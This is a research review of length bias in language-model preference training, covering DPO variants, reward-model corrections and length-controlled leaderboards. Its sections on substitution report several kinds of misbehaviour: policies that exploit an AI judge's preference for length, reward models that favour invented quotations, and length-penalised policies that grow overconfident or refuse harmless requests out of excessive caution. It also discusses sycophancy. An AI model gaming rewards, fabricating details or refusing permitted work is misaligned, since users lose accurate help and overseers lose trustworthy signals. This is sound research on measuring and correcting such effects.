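SamPO had higher raw win rates than DPO although its answers were shorter, so its advantage doesn't depend on a length correction. On Tülu 2, it prevented only about 30% of the growth in answer length that DPO caused. R-DPO prevented all of it but had a lower win rate than DPO. On Llama-3, ordinary DPO didn't lengthen answers, and the three adjusted losses made them about 11% shorter than before training.

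SamPO was less predictable on the two datasets that Park and colleagues had used. With Pythia-2.8B, it cut the average dialogue answer from DPO's 250 tokens to 113, but lengthened summaries from 54 to 70. R-DPO averaged 246 tokens on the dialogues, which would mean it had almost no effect, but the table lists the same average for an unrelated method, so this figure may be a copying error.

SimPO overcorrected badly in these experiments. Its dialogue answers averaged 15 tokens and often left out necessary content. Where a preferred answer offered to provide some links, SimPO's answer was just "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's dialogue answers to the original model's 79% of the time, so an AI judge can miss overcorrection as well as padding. On summaries, where SimPO averaged 32 tokens, its win rate was only 33%. Lu and colleagues' results may differ from Meng and colleagues' partly because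 Lu's team kept most settings the same for all methods on a given model, while Meng's team tuned each method.

LD-DPO also keeps the sum, but multiplies the log probabilities of tokens past the shorter answer's length by a number α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α in R-DPO). In the running example, the long answer's first 50 tokens count in full and the other 150 are weighted by α. With α at 0.5, the long answer's sum falls from 4.0 to 2.5, while the short answer's stays at 1.0. With α at 0, both sums are 1.0, and with α at 1, the loss is ordinary DPO.

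Liu and colleagues justify LD-DPO by showing that DPO's loss is more sensitive to the probability of the longer answer, because that probability is smaller. But the two answers have equal effects if changes are measured in log probability, which is what the loss adds up, so the main support for LD-DPO is its results.

Liu and colleagues tested the losses on base and instruct versions of three open models. The table gives the instruct versions' average answer length on AlpacaEval, in tokens, and their length-controlled win rates.

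| Model | Before training | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 452 (23.5%) | 487 (25.5%) | 461 (26.3%) | 471 (26.4%) | 484 (26.1%) | 449 (28.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 326 (38.3%) | 393 (40.2%) | 318 (41.1%) | 374 (39.1%) | 368 (40.8%) | 308 (44.0%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 373 (34.1%) | 437 (35.6%) | 365 (38.9%) | 430 (35.1%) | 399 (37.1%) | 356 (40.9%) |

On AlpacaEval, LD-DPO's answers were shorter than the original model's for all six models, and R-DPO's were shorter for five. SimPO and SamPO always gave shorter answers than DPO but longer ones than the original model. The length-controlled scores alone don't show whether the judge also preferred LD-DPO's answers before any correction. For Llama-3-8B, the raw win rates on Arena-Hard help show this. LD-DPO scored 28.0% with 485 tokens, and DPO scored 27.6% with 560. LD-DPO's answers were therefore about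 13% shorter than DPO's without a lower score, though still slightly longer than the original model's 470 tokens.

Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α for LD-DPO but used fixed length settings for R-DPO and SimPO, which gives LD-DPO an advantage in the comparison. The best values for the instruct models were between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens completely gave worse results, which suggests that the later part of a longer answer often contains something raters had good reason to prefer.

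### What later comparisons found

The scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small models compared against GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers in 2026 have retested several of the losses, but still on small models from 2023 and 2024. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compared DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval and again measured length in characters.

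| Model and loss | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 1,909 | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 1,763 | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 1,900 | 70.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 1,754 | 66.1% | 73.1% |

Here SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's, by about 8% on both models. But SimPO's raw win rate with the AI judge was lower than DPO's, and it was higher only after the length correction. Neither win rate shows whether DPO's extra text was padding or useful detail. SimPO's answers were probably still longer than those of the original Gemma-2-9B, which Meng and colleagues had measured at 1,571 characters.

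Averaging also looks less essential than it did in 2024. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO without averaging had a length-controlled win rate of 19.1% on Mistral instruct. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 30.5% for the same model, also without averaging. The raw win rate was 38.2%, nearly eight points higher, which suggests that the answers were long. On Llama-3 instruct, the length-controlled score was slightly higher than the raw one.

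Differences in training data help explain why the same loss can lengthen one model's answers and shorten another's. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, measured the two datasets commonly used for the Llama-3 models. In the base model's pairs, preferred answers averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the instruct model's pairs, which it wrote itself, preferred answers were slightly shorter, averaging 357 tokens to the rejected answers' 366. This fits the finding that DPO and SimPO lengthened the base model's answers but left the instruct model's at about the same length. Length differences in the data can't explain everything, because SimPO lengthened Mistral instruct's answers by 31% even though the preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs were similar in length.

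Some newer losses don't try to remove the effect of length. Huang, Li and colleagues propose one that weights each token based on the attention it receives when the model judges the answer. The loss then multiplies the weighted average by the answer's length, so a 200-token answer still has four times the total weight of a 50-token one.

Developers can also use these losses with the explicit goal of shortening text. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) applied preference training to reasoning text and, in analyzing DPO and SimPO, found that the reward margin matters for controlling length. That margin is set by β and γ in SimPO, while in DPO it depends on β and on how likely the starting model was to write each answer.

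## Do the corrections hold when models are trained or selected against them?

Some corrections hold up when developers train a policy on the corrected reward or use that reward to choose between answers, but others fail. A reward model's score on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of which will hold up. Several leading reward models now penalise length on maths problems, and in one training experiment a length penalty made a small model's answers both shorter and less accurate. In other experiments, corrected rewards led to shorter answers that AI judges preferred, but few of the researchers checked whether anything else had got worse.

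### Reward models that penalise length

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models for remaining length bias. One is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, are recent and rank near the top of public leaderboards. Their developers had selected the training data to avoid rewarding wordiness.

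For the maths test described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short correct solution (171 words on average), a long correct one (477) and an incorrect one (184) for each grade-school problem. The table shows how often each reward model scored each correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after a correction described below. Without length bias, the figures for short and long solutions would be the same.

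| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Short, after correction | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Allen Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing on the short solutions. It did well on the long ones only because the correct solution was now much longer than the incorrect one. The four newer models had the opposite problem. The Allen model clearly overcorrected, scoring a wrong answer above a right one in 19% of cases when the right one was short and in 44% when it was long.

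Some of that gap could be justified, because a fairly small model wrote the long versions and may have added mistakes or clumsy explanations that deserved a lower score.

The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a test set that mixes several kinds of request, their scores still rose with length. The rank correlations were 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Part of this may be because some requests need longer answers, and part may come from the test set. *UNMASK* (2026), which searched text datasets for superficial cues, found that length and formatting help predict which answers RewardBench 2 labels as better. A reward model can therefore give a padded maths solution a lower score and still score long answers higher elsewhere, and a single overall correlation would not show the difference.

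### Removing a length direction

The correction in *One Bias After Another* works inside a finished reward model. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, then calculates the score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for long correct solutions and subtracted the average for short correct ones. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p that separates long solutions from short ones. For any new answer with list h, they remove the part that lies along p:

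corrected h = h − (p · h) p.

Suppose the list had only two numbers and p were (0.6, 0.8). An answer at (5, 10) has p · h = 11, so the correction moves it to (−1.6, 1.2). A padded version of the same answer might sit five units further along p, at (8, 14). The correction also moves that version to (−1.6, 1.2), so the two answers get the same score.

The method needs no retraining, and it can correct a bias in either direction. It raised the Allen model's accuracy on long correct solutions by 19 points. It also removed DeBERTa's reliance on length, which left that model's accuracy near chance whether the correct solution was long or short. The small gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

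Removing the direction cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen model. The increase makes sense if the correction was undoing a penalty on length, but a developer aiming for zero correlation would have counted it as a failure.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

A test set's answers are fixed, but training changes which answers the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, even though every test score is identical.

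Their proof uses three abstract features, which we can think of as length, confident tone and quality. The reward model adds all three together, and the correction takes length out. In the test answers the three features are unrelated, but in the starting policy's own answers they may go together. With features that follow a bell curve, the correction changes the average quality of the trained policy's answers by

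change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β,

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The same formula gives the change in confident tone. It follows the rule from Shapira and colleagues that training on a reward moves each feature according to its covariance with that reward. The table uses a β of 1 and covariances of 0, 0.1 or 0.5 in either direction.

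| The starting policy's longer answers tend to be | Change in confident tone | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, with the same tone | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| Worse and more confident | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a different tone |
| Slightly better and more confident | −0.5 | −0.1 | Worse answers and a different tone |
| Better, with the same tone | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

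The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in all four rows, so any score calculated from them, including accuracy and the correlation with length, is the same too. Knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help tell the rows apart, because they differ only in what the starting policy tends to write.

Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when another unwanted feature changes and the answers get no better. Their definition counts changes in either direction, so a length correction that also made a policy less boastful would not qualify as a clean success, though most users would probably welcome the change.

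A correction that happens to shrink the scores could also keep answers short just by weakening the training. Halving every score, for example, leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled and moves less from its starting point.

The proof shows that test scores can mislead, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 research in which policies were optimised against ten reward models of varying accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy on a standard benchmark and the results was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Test scores were useful there, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

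Applying the original and corrected rewards to the same starting policy and comparing the resulting answers would give more informative evidence. Developers can do this with a short training run or, with less compute, through best-of-N selection, where the policy generates N answers and the reward model selects one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the answers' quality, length, stated confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user). They also recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction, and repeating the comparison with a starting policy from a different model family.

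### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues ran such a comparison with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each setting. They tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and on TriviaQA, where the policy has to produce the answer itself. The policies also gave a probability that each of their TriviaQA answers was correct.

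| | Starting model | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers dropped for wrong ones when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

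The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with no penalty, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. A developer who checked only those two figures would have missed a 15-point drop in TriviaQA accuracy. The policy also became slightly more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed none of these measures much, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy, shown in the last row, did not change significantly.

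Lamparth and colleagues conclude that pressure to write more had turned into pressure to sound sure. They argue that expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models already give lower scores to answers that express doubt. *One Bias After Another* supports the second point. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by an average of 27 points across four benchmarks.

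The results only partly support this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four fifths of that growth came from the policy getting more answers wrong. Stated confidence rose by only four points. The penalty may have made the policy's answers less accurate, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, and they did not count refusals.

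The size of the penalty matters too. With λ at 4, answers averaged 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, and none of the losses was clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers suspect four runs were too few to detect an effect. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers shorter than they had been before training.

There was also little length bias to correct in this experiment. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a cap of 256 tokens during training may have limited the growth. On maths, the reward model already penalised wordy solutions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the dangers of penalising length too heavily than about how to repair a reward that doubles the length of answers.

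The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single AI judge graded the TriviaQA answers. For the four runs with the strongest penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, but even the top of that range is below the 0.53 to 0.58 interval for training without a penalty.

### Other features that can take length's place

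A policy can exploit other features only if the reward model favours them, and separate research suggests that this one does. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of Skywork-Llama-8B in which the auditors rewrote answers without changing their length. Of the 17 changes they tried, the reward model favoured ten that an AI judge rated as worse, including triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details. The auditors caution that a policy won't necessarily learn everything its reward model favours.

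A model can also shorten its responses by refusing to answer. Lamparth and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which policies trained with a length penalty began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. They give examples but do not compare how often policies trained with and without the penalty refuse.

A reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shifted in the same direction. The researchers reweighted the preference pairs in its training data to reduce its biases. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The retrained reward model scored short refusals of harmless requests more favourably, and its accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points. Nobody trained a policy on it, so its effect on generated answers is unknown.

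Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in existing responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors asked whether they had behaved badly. They analysed posts where other Reddit users thought the author had. Among 14,375 responses, those that an AI judge labelled as endorsing the author were about 125 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post.

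This is a correlation in existing responses, and nobody varied their length to test its effect. It may exist because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. It also depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the same models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the author had no reliable link to the length of the open-ended response. The finding is a reason to check whether length corrections affect sycophancy, but it does not show that penalising length makes models flatter their users.

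It may not be possible to correct sycophancy the same way as length. *One Bias After Another* also tried removing a direction for agreement with the user, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

### Re-testing a published correction

Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the average reward for answers of similar length, had worked well in their own experiments. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested it on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*, alongside that paper's own correction. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, then selected the answer each reward model scored highest before and after correction.

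With all prompts pooled, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But when a reward model is used to choose an answer, the comparison is only between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the average correlation within each prompt, followed by the length-controlled win rate of the answers chosen after correction against those chosen before it.

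| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After removing the length direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
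| Allen Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

With the calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before, and two of those three had previously favoured longer answers.

For example, suppose requests for recipes get long answers with high scores, and trivia questions get short answers with low scores. Reward then rises with length across the whole set, even if length makes no difference to how two recipes score. The calibration would treat the overall pattern as bias and lower the longer recipe's score.

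On grade-school maths, the calibration instead left all five reward models favouring longer solutions. Harder problems may have both longer solutions and lower scores, in which case subtracting the average would add points for length. The average accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the Allen model's accuracy dropped by 3.6 points. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy to 62.8%.

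The effects on answer quality were small. With the calibration, win rates ranged from 1.8 points below even to 1.2 points above. The other correction produced the biggest loss in the table. It reduced the Allen model's length bias almost to zero but still led to worse choices.

These results don't refute the earlier ones. In Huang and colleagues' own DPO experiments, reward models also chose among answers to the same prompt, and calibration helped in all four comparisons, but the policies were larger and the reward models were different. The newer reward models in the re-test had little length bias left within each prompt, so a correction based on the overall pattern could easily overcorrect. It makes sense for a developer to measure the bias among answers to the same prompt before trying to remove it.

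### What the published studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward biases, many of them aimed at length. They found that none had the evidence they consider necessary to show that it removed a bias without changing another feature or making answers worse.

In five of the 30, answers got worse in at least one setting. Two of the five are the corrections in the re-test, and two involve balancing the preference data by length. The fifth is R-DPO, the version of DPO with a length penalty. At one value of β, it lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues described the difference as not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant, but each setting had only one training run.

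Another twelve methods produced better answers by the researchers' own measures, but the researchers didn't check other features enough. For the remaining thirteen, the published results don't show how the correction itself affected the quality of a policy's answers.

The survey mostly found missing measurements, which do not show that the corrections failed. Most of the studies also appeared before anyone had proposed this standard. No study could meet it completely, because there is always another feature to check. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a thorough test can only rule out changes in the features it measures. Their criticism is strongest for stated confidence, which none of the 30 studies measured in the trained policy's answers.

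Some of the twelve successes are quite convincing. According to the survey, the fitted-curve correction from Zhao and colleagues, a separate team, produced shorter answers and higher length-controlled win rates in all seven settings they reported, including best-of-N selection, DPO and reinforcement learning. After DPO, scores also rose on MT-Bench and an instruction-following test. A penalty that had badly damaged the policy would probably have lowered at least one of these scores, though neither test is designed to detect overconfidence.

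For CROME, another of the twelve, the researchers did check a feature they had not set out to change. In best-of-N selection, responses chosen with the corrected reward refused harmless requests only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those chosen with the uncorrected one, so substitution can evidently be small.

Training against a corrected reward can also show little because the correction is weak. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that policies trained on its corrected reward kept their reasoning and knowledge skills. But the correction lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, and the other methods in that comparison lowered it less.

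Other researchers have begun correcting for several features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five, including length, the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks. This leaves a policy fewer easy ways to raise its reward, but users would still need to check what the trained policy writes.

The substitution result still lacks independent tests. Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both *One Bias After Another* and the paper on substitution, and both papers include the re-test of the calibration, so they don't count as separate confirmations. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the training experiment with a larger policy or a different reward model.

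## What do length-controlled evaluations measure?

Many of the experiments above used the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to measure success. This number estimates how often an AI judge would have preferred a model's answers if they had been the same length as the baseline's. Chatbot Arena makes a similar adjustment to ratings based on human votes. Both make it harder for a model to rank higher by padding its answers. But they don't measure how wordy a model is, and they raise its score little or not at all for cutting unnecessary text.

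### How wordy models climbed AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval started as a development tool for Alpaca, an instruction-following model. The researchers chose its 805 instructions to represent what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. They randomised the order of the two answers so that the judge could not favour a model because of where its answer appeared. They did not control for length, because human raters in their data also preferred longer answers.

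That decision mattered more once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard. According to Dubois and colleagues, models could then exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. In March 2024, an open model called Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, using the best of 16 attempts at each answer, had a win rate of 34.9% against GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, had 29.0%. The open model's answers averaged 2,616 characters, nearly twice Claude's 1,388.

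### The regression, step by step

Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a probability from several added terms, to the judge's past decisions:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term).

The model term is a single number for how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being easier for the baseline than others. It multiplies the instruction's difficulty by a number for how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty.

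The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences),

where φ is the strength of the length effect for the tested model. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further stretch of text counts for less. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76 × φ, and one that is two standard deviations longer gets 0.96 × φ.

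The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, then fit the other parameters for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of earlier models. With 128 models and 805 instructions, the regression has 1,189 parameters, fitted to about 103,000 judgments.

The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability across instructions, recalculated with the length term set to zero. In an invented example with three instructions, the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, and the instruction terms are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The standard deviation of the length differences over the whole benchmark is 400 characters.

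| Instruction | Extra characters | Model and instruction terms | Length term | Predicted win rate | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a weekend trip | 400 | −0.10 | +0.76 | 66% | 48% |
| Name a capital city | 200 | −0.40 | +0.46 | 52% | 40% |
| Write a cover letter | 800 | −0.70 | +0.96 | 57% | 33% |
| Average | | | | 58% | 40% |

The model beats the baseline on the raw score but loses to it on the length-controlled score. The controlled score of 40% comes entirely from the formula, with no new answers from the model or new comparisons by the judge.

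When a model writes less than the baseline, its length terms are usually negative, and removing them raises its score. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049 characters per answer, and most commercial models wrote less. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while the Snorkel model fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

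The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. Developers may not have intended this, since training against an ordinary reward model can lengthen answers even if nobody is aiming at a leaderboard.

### How well the correction works

A simple way to test a length correction is to ask the same model for longer or shorter answers. Dubois and colleagues told several models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. The table shows how the models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's default answers changed.

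| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Default, raw | Default, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
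| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

Changing one sentence in the prompt to ask for more or less detail could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but its length-controlled rate by only 10. Claude 2.1's length-controlled rate was five points behind the older GPT-4's on default prompts, and asking Claude for more detail closed the gap. The remaining effect may be partly fair, since asking for detail can make answers better as well as longer, and asking for brevity can make a model leave out something useful.

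The second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, using 38 models that appeared on both. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for length at that time, so the human votes behind its ranking had some length bias. Weakening the AI judge's preference for length brought AlpacaEval closer to those votes, which suggests that the judge had favored length more than the voters did. The 0.98 correlation with Arena's ranking therefore doesn't show that the controlled score is free of length bias.

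A correction that compensates for short answers can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were about as long as the baseline's and much better. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Because the model now lost whenever its answer was short, the regression could attribute the losses to length and predict a much higher win rate at equal length. Adding a penalty for large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first, reduced the controlled score to 12.2%.

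They also compared their method with two simpler ones that others had suggested. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Length balancing averages the win rate where the model's answer was longer and the win rate where it was shorter.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, default and detailed prompts | Points gained by cutting answers short |
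|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing fails badly when most answers are truncated, because the few left at full length make up half of the score. Normalisation is less affected by truncation than the regression, but its results are harder to interpret as win rates. With the regression, a model compared with itself still has a 50% win rate, and swapping the two models turns a 40% win rate into 60%.

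### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024 in *Does style matter?* The post opens with users' questions about why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low.

The Arena already used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into ratings. Style control adds four terms to it:

P(A beats B) = σ(rating of A − rating of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

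The z values compare the two answers on length in tokens and on the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each starts as

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

which LMSYS then normalises so that the four coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 tokens matter more between short answers. It gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

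AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while the Arena estimates one effect for all voters and all models. The next table gives the coefficients from August 2024 and those that LMArena published in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* in April 2025. LMArena, the company that took over the site from LMSYS, is now called Arena.

| Feature | 2024, length only | 2024, formatting only | 2024, both | 2025, with tone and emoji added |
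|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

In the full 2024 version, the length coefficient was eight times as large as the next largest. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, then when two models are rated equally, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once LMSYS also controlled for length, so a large part of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

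The adjustment moved some models a long way. Models can share a rank when their ratings are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had the largest coefficient, but it does not explain every change in rank. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone. A model's change in rank depends both on how much voters respond to a given difference in length or formatting, which the coefficient measures, and on how far the model's answers differ from other models' answers. The formatting-only figures also include some of the effect of length, because LMSYS did not control for length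 in that version.

The shifts were similar on the harder prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and Grok-2 mini fell from fifth to 13th.

Style control was optional at first, and in April 2025 The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) still described it as a setting to activate. It evidently became the default for ordinary chat between then and 26 August 2025, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded an exception for the ranking of models that search the web. That ranking would use the formula without style control, because style affected those votes differently.

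The April 2025 coefficients appear to be the latest for which LMArena has published numbers. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, calls the style coefficients fairly stable over time but shows them only in charts. Outsiders can estimate the coefficients themselves, because the company released the 140,000 conversations behind that analysis and later its ranking code. In May 2026 it added terms for two other biases: voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of comparison, and the advantage a model gets when an earlier answer in the conversation came from the same developer.

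### What an adjusted score cannot show

A length-controlled score compares answers as if they were equally long, but it doesn't measure whether that length suits the question. On AlpacaEval, the shared length is that of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which averaged roughly 340 words. For a question about the largest planet, the regression would compare two models as if both had written as much as GPT-4 Turbo, even if one word was enough.

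When a model writes much less than the baseline, the correction raises its score on the assumption that longer answers would have won more often. This nearly doubled the score of the June 2023 GPT-4. The assumption may be right, but the model may also have had nothing useful to add. The estimate is weakest for models whose answers are nearly always longer or nearly always shorter than the baseline's. Few of their comparisons involve answers of similar length, so the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve that the researchers chose.

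Setting the length term to zero also removes credit for useful detail, a harder problem already seen in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, this hid most of a quality difference that people could see.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, meaning that nobody varied the length of the answers to see how the votes changed. Something the formula leaves out may increase both length and quality. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step on a logic question. It hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. It also says that deciding what to control for is partly a matter of interpretation, and it presented the controlled ranking alongside the ordinary one so that readers could see the effects of style and substance separately.

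Dubois and colleagues describe length as a "mediator", meaning that a model's identity affects the judge's choice partly through length. They split the effect into a direct part, which reflects the quality of the answer, and an indirect part, which passes through length. The split works if the indirect part is a mistake by the judge. But when a model's answers are longer because they contain more relevant information, some of the indirect part also reflects quality, and the controlled score leaves that out.

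"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" acknowledges that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplifying assumption. The method was tested only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English instructions and one prompt for the judge, and it does not address the other weaknesses of AI judges. The paper defends it on practical grounds, because the controlled score agrees better with human rankings and shifts much less when the prompt changes.

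Neither adjustment shortens a model's answers. If a model starts writing twice as much without changing the quality of its answers, an ideal controlled score stays the same. To judge wordiness, a reader has to start from the average length, which AlpacaEval lists next to the win rates.

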